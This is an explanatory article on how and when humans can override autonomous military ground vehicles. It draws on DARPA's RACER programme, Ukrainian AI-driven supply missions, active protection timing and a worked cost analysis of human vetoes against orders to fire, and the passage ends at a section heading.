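# Human override of autonomous military ground vehicles

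## The human's place in controlling a military ground vehicle

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no person aboard. A soldier may drive it by radio, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the work. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, breach obstacles, find mines, scout ahead of troops and, in some cases, carry weapons. An optionally crewed vehicle can run with or without people inside, so it has seats, controls and protection for them. Software in both types now does work that crews used to do. Armies must therefore decide when a person may override the software, meaning change or stop an action it has selected, and where that person should be.

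Uncrewed aircraft preceded uncrewed ground vehicles by decades. In *Autonomous Systems in AFV Design*, a student paper on armoured fighting vehicles for the Canadian Forces College, Major Alex Nitu (2019) attributes the delay to the conditions on the ground. A land vehicle has to deal with sand, mud, rubble and an enemy who disrupts the plan, while an aircraft flies through a fairly uniform medium between known points. The land vehicle also needs people nearby to refuel it, repair it and pull it out of ditches.

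The war in Ukraine has sped up the military use of ground robots. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, reports that many American UGVs are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. This matters for override because operators have more actions to overrule when a vehicle does more by itself.

### One vehicle, several jobs

Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot* (2020) explains that in a traditional crew, the driver watches only the path ahead and the gunner only the current target, while the commander looks in all directions for the next target, threat or route. The crew's work can be divided further into driving, watching, self-protection, choosing targets and firing, and an army can automate each of these to a different degree.

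Driving includes both choosing a route and steering. At Fort Hood, Texas, in 2026, combat engineers gave their vehicles a GPS location and left most of the routing to the software, according to the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*. Nitu mentions that a crewed vehicle, the French Leclerc tank, can also follow a series of waypoints without its driver. Open country is the hard part because the software has only partial information about the ground. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its off-road driving programme, RACER, around this problem, using software that predicts the terrain ahead.

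Scanning through a sight for hours is tiring, and a gunner's skill and alertness vary. ATLAS, a US Army test programme that Nitu describes, used image recognition to do the scanning and pass what it found to the gunner. The Army projected that crews would acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast, but the system was still being tested in 2019.

Military vehicles have long been able to protect themselves without a person controlling each response. Reactive armour consists of metal plates with explosive between them; when a projectile starts to break through the outer layer, the struck segment detonates and disrupts it. Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena, use sensors and launchers to detect and destroy an incoming rocket or missile before it hits. A rocket travelling at 300 metres a second from 150 metres away arrives in half a second,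 which is too little time for a person to see it, judge it and press a button. Slower threats leave time for a person to approve the response. In August 2026 soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, took a counter-drone turret called Edda to a live-fire exercise. It tracks small drones by sound and sight, but a person must authorise the response, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*.

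Choosing a target means deciding that a particular object is an enemy worth attacking. Software can do much of the work between that decision and firing the weapon. Breaking Defense described recognition systems that pick out a likely target and aim the main gun at it, while the Army still required a human to make the decision to fire.

Automating even one or two of these jobs can affect how well a force fights. In a 2002 RAND Corporation computer war game cited by Nitu, a heavy American brigade with its ordinary equipment destroyed 1.25 enemy vehicles for each vehicle it lost. The ratio rose to 1.59 with active protection, and to 2.45 when the brigade also had a targeting aid much like ATLAS. The vehicles in the game were crewed, so the results apply to helping a crew and provide almost no evidence about replacing one.

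Neither "autonomous" nor "remote-controlled" accurately describes the vehicles in a DARPA test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, because the level of human control varied widely within a single team. An operator received satellite imagery of a simulated threat and sent four RACER vehicles to investigate. One climbed a hill while the other three waited. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that it stopped halfway up after spotting a possible target. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away. Jason Gregory of DARPA said that the robots do all the moving and detecting but do not fire until a human orders it, according to *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese round-up of foreign press reports.

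### In, on and out of the loop

In the usual shorthand, a decision is a loop that runs from sensing to acting, and the human is in, on or outside the loop.

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Firing at Fort Knox worked this way. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it in time. Tech Briefs' *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments* describes a University of Washington safety operator in roughly this role at Fort Irwin, California, monitoring a RACER vehicle as it drove itself over a course. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene before the machine's action takes effect, as when reactive armour detonates.

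A person's role in controlling a vehicle depends largely on whether they can intervene in time. Someone who watches a screen but cannot react before the weapon fires is out of the loop for that shot, even if the manual describes the arrangement differently. The person's role can also depend on the period considered. A crew that can switch off an active protection system between attacks supervises it over an afternoon, but has no influence over any single interception.

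The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses its own terms, which fit the shorthand fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene and end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which corresponds to a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention by an operator once activated.

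These definitions cause confusion in two ways. Supervised weapons count as a subset of autonomous ones, so an "autonomous weapon" in the American sense may well have a person watching it. And a fire-and-forget missile can count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even if nobody can call the missile back. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote in July 2026 that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the categories; an update to the directive was then pending. The directive also does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a supply robot that picks its own way through a village, although a bad choice of route can kill someone.

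### Approval, veto and takeover

A person can control a machine's choice by approving it, vetoing it or taking over. Approval comes before the act. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles at Fort Knox could find a target, but the operator had "to approve any type of engagement". A veto only stops or forbids an act, as when an operator halts a self-driving vehicle that is heading for a bog. In a takeover, the person steers, aims or fires in the machine's place. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) quotes an Army official who found that off-road driving needed "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in".

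An operator can stop a shot by withholding approval or by issuing a veto, but the two arrangements differ when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, dead or cut off, a vehicle that needs approval does not fire, while one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead. An army that cares most about preventing wrongful shots will prefer to require approval. One that fears being hit while it waits for an answer will lean towards a veto, at least for self-protection. US policy makes some allowance for this. Supervised weapons that defend a vehicle by engaging objects, such as incoming missiles, can skip the senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass.

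Taking over a vehicle demands far more of the operator and the communications link than approving or vetoing its actions. An approval or a veto can be sent as a very short message. Teleoperation, the continuous remote driving or aiming of a vehicle through its cameras, needs steady video from the vehicle, steady commands back to it, and a practised operator. A veto can also be harmful, because a vehicle that halts on an open slope under fire may be worse off than one that kept to a mediocre route. The operator who stopped it then has to find a better option or hand control back.

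### Inside, nearby or far away

Once wires and software carry a crew's commands, the crew no longer has to sit beside the gun. Russia's T-14 tank already seats all three crew members side by side in the hull, with no one in the turret. Nitu asks whether the crew needs to be in the vehicle at all, and compares three imagined designs for the next twenty years.

A crewed vehicle carries a driver, a gunner and a commander. Software takes over much of their work, and the older manual controls stay as a backup. An enemy can jam the crew's radio, but this doesn't stop them from controlling the vehicle. They can also repair it or dig it out. However, they run the same risk of being killed in it as twentieth-century tank crews did.

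The second design has no room for people, so it can be smaller. Its operators control it by satellite from hundreds of kilometres away or from their home country. They can work in shifts, and harder tasks can have more operators. Nitu imagines three people commanding four vehicles across open terrain, or five or more people operating one vehicle in a confused fight. This design depends entirely on the control link, the connection between operator and vehicle, and nobody is nearby to help if the vehicle gets stuck in mud.

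In the third, the operators stay within a few kilometres, riding in a second armoured vehicle. The US Army has similar plans. The Congressional Research Service describes robotic combat vehicles that soldiers would operate from crewed vehicles in the same family. In the 2020 trials that Breaking Defense covered, the control vehicle was a Bradley infantry carrier with workstations in its passenger cabin. Two soldiers operated each robot, one driving and the other handling the gun and sensors.

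Nitu concludes that future designs will probably be "optionally-manned near-autonomous AFVs remotely commanded by a nearby crew". Nitu argues from hypothetical cases, not trials, so the paper is more useful for laying out the options than as evidence for one of them. Nitu's preferred vehicle is still designed to carry a crew, although the operators would normally stay outside. It therefore keeps its seats and much of the bulk that a design without a crew could shed.

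A person's location also does not determine how much control they have. A crew sitting inside a tank is out of the loop when its reactive armour goes off, while an operator on another continent can be in the loop for every shot.

### The dispute

The case for a human override is that machines make mistakes, some of them fatal and some of them obvious to anyone watching. Campaigners have made this case most forcefully about weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), together with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urged the United States to adopt national rules that prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, and to work for a treaty that does the same. The Department of Defense uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it also wants people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The case is more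 modest for driving, where software gets stuck and a soldier who can take the controls may save the vehicle and its load.

People often raise two objections to this together. The first is that if the operator knows less than the machine, many of the operator's corrections will turn a right choice into a wrong one. A vehicle may have cameras on every side, sensors that work in the dark and software that notices a camouflaged gun most gunners would miss, while its operator may have only a narrow video picture and a few seconds to decide. This objection applies wherever the operator sits. It is strongest against routine intervention and much weaker against an operator who steps in rarely and only when the error is plain.

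The other objection is that a crew makes the vehicle larger, because people need space, seats, hatches and armour. Designers have known for some eighty years that a smaller crew allows a vehicle that is cheaper, lighter and harder to hit. In a 2025 article from Joint Base San Antonio, the maker of ULTRA, an off-road UGV that carries up to 1,000 pounds, puts its cost at less than a tenth of a traditional crewed combat vehicle's. That comparison favours the seller, since a light load-carrier also lacks most of what makes a combat vehicle expensive. The objection applies only to having a person aboard, so someone who fully accepts it can still want an operator outside the vehicle with a radio and a stop button.

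Much of the disagreement is therefore about questions that can be checked: whether the vehicle or its operator has more information at the moment of decision, when an override by the less informed of the two still improves the result, how much weight, expense and loss of life a crew adds, and how close an operator must be for an override to arrive in time to help.

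## What the vehicle knows and what its operator knows

A common argument for machine control, that the vehicle has better information than anyone supervising it, is true for some jobs but not others. A vehicle's computer receives far more measurements of its surroundings than an operator sees. But more data does not always lead to a better conclusion, and the vehicle's sensors cannot detect some of the facts that matter most in war. Driving is the easiest job to examine because researchers have published both how the software works and how often people have to correct it.

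### From sensors to steering

The test vehicles in RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, carry several kinds of sensor because each kind misses something. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) lists lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, radar, stereo cameras, colour and infrared cameras, event sensors that register changes in brightness, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Lidar gives the shape of the ground even in the dark, but a clump of grass and a boulder can have much the same shape, so cameras help tell them apart. The inertial sensors let the software estimate how far the vehicle has moved and tilted, so it can line up each new scan with the last.

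Most off-road software then maps the immediate surroundings, works out where the vehicle can go, and plans a path towards the goal, as Triest, Shaban and colleagues explain in *TravSUITE* (2026). Their system, which they tested on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, keeps a map 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 20 metres high, centred on the vehicle. The map is made of blocks 40 centimetres across and 10 centimetres high. As the vehicle moves, the software adds new lidar and camera readings to these blocks, which gives a fuller picture than any single scan.

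A neural network turns this into two flat maps. One gives each patch of ground a cost, which is low for a clear trail and high for a tree trunk, and the other gives it a maximum sensible speed. The network learned the costs from about four hours of recorded expert driving, not from hand-written rules, by adjusting them until the lowest-cost route on the map resembled the one the driver had taken. It also learned to fill in ground that the sensors could not yet see, such as the area behind a bush, because the recordings included what the sensors captured there once the vehicle had driven past.

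The planner simulates many possible paths across the map and gives each one a total:

total = cost of the ground crossed + K × distance still left to the goal

A path that breaks a speed limit gets a penalty so large that the planner in effect rules it out. For other paths, the planner multiplies the remaining distance to the destination by a number, K, adds a penalty for rough or risky ground, and chooses the path with the lowest total. A higher K makes the vehicle accept worse ground to get closer to its destination. For example, a path through tall grass has a ground penalty of 12 and ends 20 metres from the goal, while the trail has a ground penalty of 4 and ends 26 metres away. With K at 1, the planner chooses the trail, which totals 30 against 32 for the grass. With K at 2, it chooses the grass, which totals 52 against 56 for the trail. The vehicle's sensors cannot determine what K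 should be, because that depends on its orders. A vehicle taking ammunition to a platoon that has almost run out should probably accept more risk than one bringing spare batteries.

The vehicle then starts along the path the software rates best, and the software updates the map and repeats the calculation. On the test vehicle, the software remade the map about five times a second.

Delay in this cycle limits speed. *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes driving software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the RACER teams. The older version took 500 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into an estimate of where the vehicle could go, and a new network cut this to 140 milliseconds. At 30 miles an hour, a vehicle travels 6.7 metres in 500 milliseconds and 1.9 metres in 140.

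Laser measurements also become sparser with distance because the pulses spread out as they travel. Fewer of them land on a rock 80 metres away than on one at 10 metres, and dust, fog and rain make the readings worse. A follow-up paper, *RoadRunner M&M* (2024), describes the older software as unreliable at long range and at higher speeds for this reason. Where the software had no measurements, it filled the gaps by extending the ground it had measured.

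### What reaches the operator

According to DARPA, a RACER vehicle's sensors and computer produce four terabytes of data an hour, or about 8.9 gigabits a second. A compressed high-definition video stream needs roughly 5 megabits a second, so an operator watching one stream receives about 1/1,800 of the data the vehicle produces.

That ratio exaggerates the operator's disadvantage. Successive laser scans of the same hillside are mostly repetition, and video compression removes a lot of detail that a viewer would hardly miss. The loss of particular kinds of information is more serious. On a flat screen a ditch can look like a shadow, whereas lidar may measure the drop. A driver in the seat feels the vehicle tilt, bounce and lose its grip, but a remote operator has to infer this from a shaking picture. The operator also sees events slightly late because of the delay in the control link.

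Sending all of the vehicle's data to the operator is unrealistic. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale off-road research vehicle, gives the usual engineering explanation: all the driving software must run on board because GPS and communications are often unreliable away from roads. The detailed measurements stay on the vehicle, and an operator outside it receives only a selection of them.

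The software also discards information. The Soviet TM-62, a common anti-tank mine, is about 32 centimetres across, so it would fit inside one 40-centimetre block of the map that Triest and colleagues used. For each block, the software keeps heights and a numerical summary of what the cameras recorded. A person looking at the original picture might notice freshly dug soil that this summary does not preserve.

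The source of the operator's information also matters. If the operator sees only the vehicle's own video, the software already has the same video, and the operator can do better only by interpreting it more intelligently. An operator who can see the vehicle from outside, or who has pictures from a drone overhead, has evidence that the software lacks.

### When people step in

People sometimes interpret the scene better than the vehicle's software does, though better software is already reducing this advantage. *PIVOT* (2026) sorts human interventions into necessary ones, where the ground really was impassable, and needless ones, where the software had refused ground that the vehicle could have crossed. Over five repeated trials, a program that judged the terrain by its shape caused eight needless interventions, in which a person recognised that the ground was passable. PIVOT, which also uses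 a model trained on images and language, caused three necessary interventions and no needless ones, but added about 20 minutes of driving. According to Triest and colleagues, tall vegetation is a well-known cause of such refusals because it stands as high as a wall but gives way when a vehicle pushes through it.

At other times the vehicle doesn't have the data. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports eight interventions on one long drive. Five happened because the tyres slipped on wet ground, which is a hardware problem. Two involved small trees that were outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the sensor posts. The last happened because the path planner had smoothed out a series of tight turns between trees. An operator using the same camera would have missed the two small trees too, but someone standing nearby could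 have seen them.

The software can also handle every metre of ground correctly and still be going the wrong way. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an operator stepped in when the vehicle was about to drive into dangerous terrain or had taken a route it could leave only by doubling back. Software with a map that extends 50 metres in each direction can easily drive into a dead end. At 30 miles an hour, the vehicle reaches the edge of such a map in under four seconds. A person with a paper map may know that the valley ahead has no way out.

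Triest and colleagues measured how often a safety operator had to intervene on a hard course. Four versions of the software each drove the vehicle about 1.4 kilometres through snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. The operator could take over only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress, and then drove past the obstacle and handed control back. The versions needed between one and four interventions, or one every 350 to 1,400 metres, at average speeds of 16 to 19 kilometres an hour. With so few runs, a difference between one intervention and two is little evidence that one version is better than another.

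Counting interventions also leaves out how far the operator drove each time. If an operator takes over eight times on a 20-kilometre route, for ten metres each time, the software still drives 99.6% of the way. If the operator takes over once for 1.4 kilometres, the software drives 93%. The short corrections require the operator's constant attention, while the long takeover may show that the software could not handle a whole stretch of the route.

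### What RACER achieved

RACER ran from 2021 until early 2026. Its minimum goal was to match a human driver or a remotely driven vehicle, according to Tech Briefs' *Pushing the Limits with Autonomous Driving Control*. In the first phase, DARPA wanted the vehicles to average 18 kilometres an hour, with no more than one intervention every 2 kilometres.

The programme's field experiments became longer and faster. The figures below come from DARPA (2022) for the first experiment, a DARPA statement published by the security news site HSToday for the third, and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) for the fourth.

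| Experiment | Runs | Length of each run | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Irwin, March–April 2022 | More than 40 | About 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| Fort Irwin, March 2023 | More than 55 | About 4 to 11 miles | About 25 mph |
| Texas, late 2023 | More than 30 | 3 to 10 miles | 30 mph |

Top speeds overstate how quickly the vehicles cover ground. In the March 2023 experiment, they covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course, an average of 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour. That is slightly below the first-phase target.

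The Texas experiment is better evidence of what the software can do in a place it has not seen. Neither team had driven in that area or received sensor data from it, and neither got any practice before the official runs. The uncrewed vehicles crossed creeks, ditches and dense brush, and performed as well at night as by day. DARPA also drove a 12-ton tracked vehicle, the RACER Heavy Platform, for more than 30 miles there, but in a simpler mode that followed a set route.

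Interventions per kilometre would be the most useful figure for judging the need for an override. DARPA said its teams were reducing this rate, but its 2024 and 2026 accounts give no count of interventions. They also don't compare the vehicles with a human driver on the same courses, so it is hard to tell from them whether RACER reached its minimum goal.

The last trials put the vehicles to military use. At Fort Hood in October 2025, combat engineers paired the heavy vehicle with a mine-clearing line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield to blast a lane through it. At Fort Irwin the next month, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes this under the heading "No Babysitter Needed". Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said that robots could replace human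 scouts who now go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. The account shows that soldiers found the vehicles useful, but it gives no speeds or distances for either event and does not establish how much help the vehicles needed.

Young also said that the team could retrain the software for new terrain in a day rather than the usual weeks. That is a large improvement for an army that moves often. It also suggests that the software still benefits from retraining when the terrain changes, and it may not have been retrained yet on the first day in a new region.

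### Supply runs in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have tried AI driving in combat conditions. In October 2026, the Lava Regiment, an uncrewed-systems unit of the National Guard's Khartiia Corps, told the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi about a supply run in the Kharkiv sector. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that the software drove 93% of a 20-kilometre route and an operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres. *Водій в зоні ризику більше не потрібен*, from the Ukrainian motoring site Auto24, adds that the operator stepped in only once, but neither report gives a reason.

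Before the mission, soldiers used a separate system with a lidar to survey the route and produce a three-dimensional model of the terrain. During the mission, cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and software from the company Apex AI chose the manoeuvres. The operator could adjust the route and set the speed for individual sections. Driving a mapped route is easier than the problem RACER tackled, since DARPA wanted vehicles that could manage without a map made in advance. It also requires someone or something to survey the route first, perhaps under fire.

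Later coverage overstated the vehicle's autonomy. In late November, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reported that the vehicle had covered nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention". The regiment's own October figures contradict this, and they deserve more trust because a unit publicising its success has little reason to invent a human takeover.

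The second mission to be reported took place earlier, in late August 2026, when soldiers of the 429th Achilles Brigade used TerMIT robots with AI KIT, a self-driving module from the manufacturer Tencore, in combat for 17 hours. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), published on 2 December, is based on details from Tencore, which called the mission the first military operation in the world with AI-controlled ground vehicles. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) points out that the company had been less certain in an interview published on 11 November, when it said only "maybe" and did not name the unit.

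AI KIT looks for a way through or for tracks that other vehicles have left. It then determines whether the robot can pass, and predefined rules set whether it goes on and what it does if it cannot. The size and general nature of an obstacle are enough to tell whether it blocks the path, so the software doesn't need to recognise it as a fallen tree or a wrecked car. At night and in bad weather, the module uses a thermal camera.

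Seventeen hours is a long time for a machine to keep working near the front, but Tencore gave no distance and no number of interventions, so nobody can work out from the figure how much of the driving the software did. The company's statements about lost communications are hard to reconcile. When Tencore launched AI KIT in October, InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) reported that a robot which lost its link could continue along its route or return to base. In December, Tencore said it was still working on robots that could keep moving without operator input, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions its customers wanted required this. Perhaps the robot can already operate without its link as long as it has GPS.

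These missions remain rare. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* covers August 2026, the month of the Achilles test, and by November the outlet was reporting more than 30,000 missions in a month. A handful of AI-driven runs, all reported by the units or companies responsible, can show that the method is possible but not how often it fails.

In the Lava account, operators could watch for mines and Russian drones while the software steered, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. The regiment gave the machine the job that depends on continuous measurement and kept people on the one that depends on what the enemy might be doing. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, described the operator's role as changing from driver to dispatcher. He hopes that one operator will eventually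 supervise several vehicles.

### Half a second to impact

An active protection system is the clearest case for leaving a decision to the machine. It measures the speed and direction of an incoming projectile and calculates whether it will hit the vehicle. If so, it launches an interceptor or a burst of fragments at the right moment.

The time available is the distance divided by the speed:

t = d / v

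A rocket travelling at 300 metres a second covers 150 metres in half a second. From 50 metres, a plausible distance in a town, it arrives in 0.17 seconds. Even from 300 metres, it takes only one second.

Even in the best case, when a person is waiting for a light with a finger already on the button, pressing it takes about a quarter of a second. A motorist surprised by something in the road typically takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to start braking. The operator of a combat vehicle would have to notice the rocket, recognise it, decide to respond and act, and the interceptor would then need time to reach it. If the human part alone took 1.5 seconds, the rocket would have to be fired from more than 450 metres away for the operator to act before it hit. Soldiers usually fire such weapons from closer than that. A remote operator would have even less time because of the delay in the control link.

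Speed is one reason to trust the machine to decide whether to stop an incoming rocket. Another is that the decision is unusually narrow. Very few objects approach a vehicle at 300 metres a second, and physics determines whether one of them will hit. The operator's wider knowledge of the battle would hardly ever change the decision, because everyone on the vehicle's side would want the rocket stopped.

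The one important exception is that a person may know about soldiers on foot beside the vehicle, or civilians in the street, whom the radar has missed. The interceptor and the exploding rocket can injure them. Half a second is too short for the person to act on this knowledge, so they have to use it in an earlier decision, such as whether to switch the system on before infantry gather around the vehicle.

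Automating the response to rockets does not by itself justify automating the response to everything that flies. A small drone approaching at 20 metres a second from 300 metres away takes 15 seconds to arrive. An alert operator can use that time to check whether it belongs to friendly troops, which cannot be determined from its speed and direction.

### What the sensors do not record

Lidar cannot detect a commander's orders, which may be to stay out of sight until another unit attacks, to avoid a certain village, or to abandon the load if the road is under fire. A vehicle's software can only take these orders into account if somebody has put them into a form it can use. The cost map that Triest and colleagues built reflects the difficulty of the ground, because it came from people driving across terrain and not from people under attack, so an exposed ridge can appear on it as excellent ground.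 RACER's managers recognised this gap. At the Texas experiment in 2023, they began work on route planning that included tactics, and discussed with soldiers what it should take into account.

Many armies already share the positions of their own troops electronically, and a vehicle could receive them as easily as an operator could. Civilians do not transmit their positions, so an operator may know where they are before the vehicle can detect them. For example, the operator may have heard at the morning briefing that families were sheltering in a school, which the vehicle's cameras could not show until it was outside the building.

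Mines can quickly make good data out of date. A drone can drop mines on a supply route an hour after a lidar survey, and a neighbouring unit may radio this to the operator while the robot is already on its way. The rules that AI KIT uses suggest that a small object such as a mine might count as passable if the software checks only whether it blocks the way. Following the tracks of earlier vehicles is a sensible way to find firm ground, but an enemy who knows about this method can lay mines in the tracks.

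An enemy uses decoys to give the vehicle's sensors false evidence. A recognition program can classify a dummy gun as real if it has the right outline and a warm engine, because those are the features the program checks. An operator may know from other sources that the real battery left the night before, or may find it suspicious that a valuable weapon is sitting in the open. Decoys can fool people too, as the Allies' inflatable tanks did in 1944. The operator's advantage comes from having a second source of information, so an operator who has only the vehicle's camera lacks that advantage.

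Much of the benefit of an operator's knowledge can come from instructions given to the vehicle before or during a journey, without anyone taking over the steering. An operator can mark a minefield on the map as forbidden ground in a few seconds, and the planner will then avoid it more consistently than a tired driver would. But it is hard to know beforehand which facts will matter. Soldiers pick up hundreds of details that seem irrelevant until a particular decision comes up, and no one will enter them all.

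An operator's information about the battle is also often outdated or wrong. Troops move without reporting it, and a road reported as mined may be clear. An operator who overrules the vehicle because of an outdated report can send it into danger that it would have avoided by relying on its sensors.

An operator who moves away from the vehicle loses the view from the driver's seat but not knowledge of the wider situation. A crew shut inside an armoured hull may know less about that situation than an operator in a command post with a map, a radio and several drone feeds. The operator needs contact with other people and sources, and being close to the vehicle provides only some of it.

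### Confident and wrong

If the software could tell when it was out of its depth, an operator could wait for it to ask for help. Often it can't. Many recognition programs have a fixed list of labels. The program gives each label a raw score and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

p(label) = e^(score for that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a program has three labels, "track", "grass" and "rock", and its camera shows it a traffic cone, which is none of these. If the image produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the three labels, the program reports "track" with 94% confidence. The 94% means that "track" fits much better than "grass" or "rock". It doesn't measure whether any of the three is correct. Training adjusts the program's scores to suit the examples it receives, but doesn't control the scores it produces for something entirely different.

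Traffic cones caused trouble on the snowy course of Triest and colleagues. The drivers' recordings contained no cones. One version of the software underestimated the hazard and planned a path straight through them. Another, which used a hand-designed cost formula, did not distinguish them well enough from the tall vegetation beside the trail. A human driver would have known at once to go round them.

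The researchers' partial remedy was to have their network estimate a range of possible costs for each patch of ground instead of a single cost. If one patch has an 80% chance of costing 1 and a 20% chance of costing 10, its average cost is 2.8, so a planner that uses averages will choose it over a patch that certainly costs 3. A planner that uses the average of the worst fifth of outcomes gives the uncertain patch a cost of 10 and will choose the certain one. With a setting like this, which became more cautious as the vehicle went faster, the vehicle drove around the cones and avoided all the other man-made obstacles. Its average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres a second.

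This helps only when the network gives the strange object a wide range of costs. It may do so for a cone, which looks odd. A mine buried under undisturbed grass looks like grass, so the network will probably give it a narrow range. The laboratory results also come from places where nobody was trying to defeat the software. In war, the enemy has a strong incentive to find out what the training data left out and put it in the vehicle's path.

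People also make confident mistakes, and a supervisor who has watched the machine succeed for hours may not notice when it fails. But people and the software tend to fail in different situations. Few soldiers would mistake a cone for open track, but most would get careless judging the depth of 50 ditches an hour.

### Which jobs favour which party

The machine should handle defence against fast rockets because it has the relevant measurements and a person cannot respond in time. The operator's role is to decide when the system should be on.

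The vehicle steers better than its operator on ground like the ground it trained on, and its advantage grows with speed, because it measures distances directly and updates its map several times a second. A person can still do better at low speed around vegetation, odd objects or tight gaps. The experiments suggest that a self-driving vehicle needs help every kilometre or so on difficult ground, and less often on a surveyed road. Those figures support keeping a means of takeover, but not having an operator correct the steering all the time.

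The operator is more often the better judge of which route to take. The vehicle's sensors reach perhaps 50 or 100 metres, while the reasons to prefer one valley to another may be kilometres away or in a message that arrived five minutes ago. The operator can usually convey this information to the vehicle by changing a waypoint or closing off an area, and the software can work out the rest.

The vehicle and its operator share the job of watching for threats. Sensors can cover every direction all night, and they detect heat and sound that a person would miss. Working out what a detection means, especially when the enemy may have staged it, depends on knowledge from outside the vehicle. Choosing what to attack depends even more on such knowledge, however good the recognition software is.

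An operator's information is therefore most useful when it comes from a source other than the vehicle. An operator who has just heard that the bridge ahead is mined has a very strong basis for overruling the vehicle, even without being able to see the bridge. If the operator sees only a compressed copy of the vehicle's own video, the basis for overruling it is weak unless the software has plainly misread the scene.

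## When overruling the machine improves the result

An operator who is wrong more often than the machine can still improve its decisions. An override changes the result only when the two disagree, so their overall accuracy matters less than which of them is right in those cases and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether an object is hostile. The machine is right with probability m and the human with probability h. Their errors are independent, which means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

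chance of disagreement = m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

The machine is the one who is right in this share of the disagreements:

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If the machine is more accurate than the human, it is right in more than half of their disagreements. An army that counted all mistakes as equally bad would therefore do worse if it always let the human overrule the machine. It could still gain by allowing only one kind of override, such as letting the human stop the machine's shots where few objects are hostile. Few armies count all mistakes as equal, since shooting a farmer is a very different mistake from letting an enemy vehicle escape.

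### A veto and an order to fire

In a hypothetical example, a machine correctly judges whether an object is hostile 95% of the time, and a human does so 85% of the time. Each is as accurate with hostile objects as with harmless ones, their errors are independent, and half of the objects are hostile. The machine is right and the human wrong in 14.25% of cases (0.95 × 0.15), and the reverse is true in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). So they disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the machine is right in 77% of those.

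Now suppose a wrongful shot is ten times as harmful as a missed hostile target. When the machine would fire and the human would hold, there is a 77% chance that the target is hostile. Firing has an expected harm of 2.3 (a 23% chance of a mistake with a harm of 10), and holding has an expected harm of 0.77. The veto therefore reduces expected harm, even though the human is wrong in more than three-quarters of vetoes.

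If the machine would hold and the human wants to fire, there is a 77% probability that the object is harmless. Firing then has an expected loss of 7.7, compared with 0.23 for holding, so the human's order to fire makes the result much worse. The human should therefore be able to stop the machine from firing but not to fire when it would hold, even though the human is equally accurate in both cases.

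The veto improves the result only if a wrongful shot is more than about 3.35 times as bad as a missed target (14.25 / 4.25). The order to fire improves it only if a missed target is more than about 3.35 times as bad as a wrongful shot. The table gives the results for 1,000 objects, with each missed target counted as 1 and each wrongful shot as 10.

| What the human can do | Wrongful shots | Missed targets | Total cost | Total cost if only 10% are hostile |
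|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the machine decides | 25 | 25 | 275 | 455 |
| Veto a shot | 4 | 96 | 134 | 87 |
| Order a shot | 96 | 4 | 966 | 1,733 |
| Both | 75 | 75 | 825 | 1,365 |

A human who can overrule the machine in both directions in effect replaces it, and the total penalty is three times that of the machine alone. The veto halves the penalty but results in nearly four times as many missed targets. Whether that is a good trade depends on the ratio of ten to one, which is a moral and military judgement that experiments cannot settle.

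### How many targets are hostile
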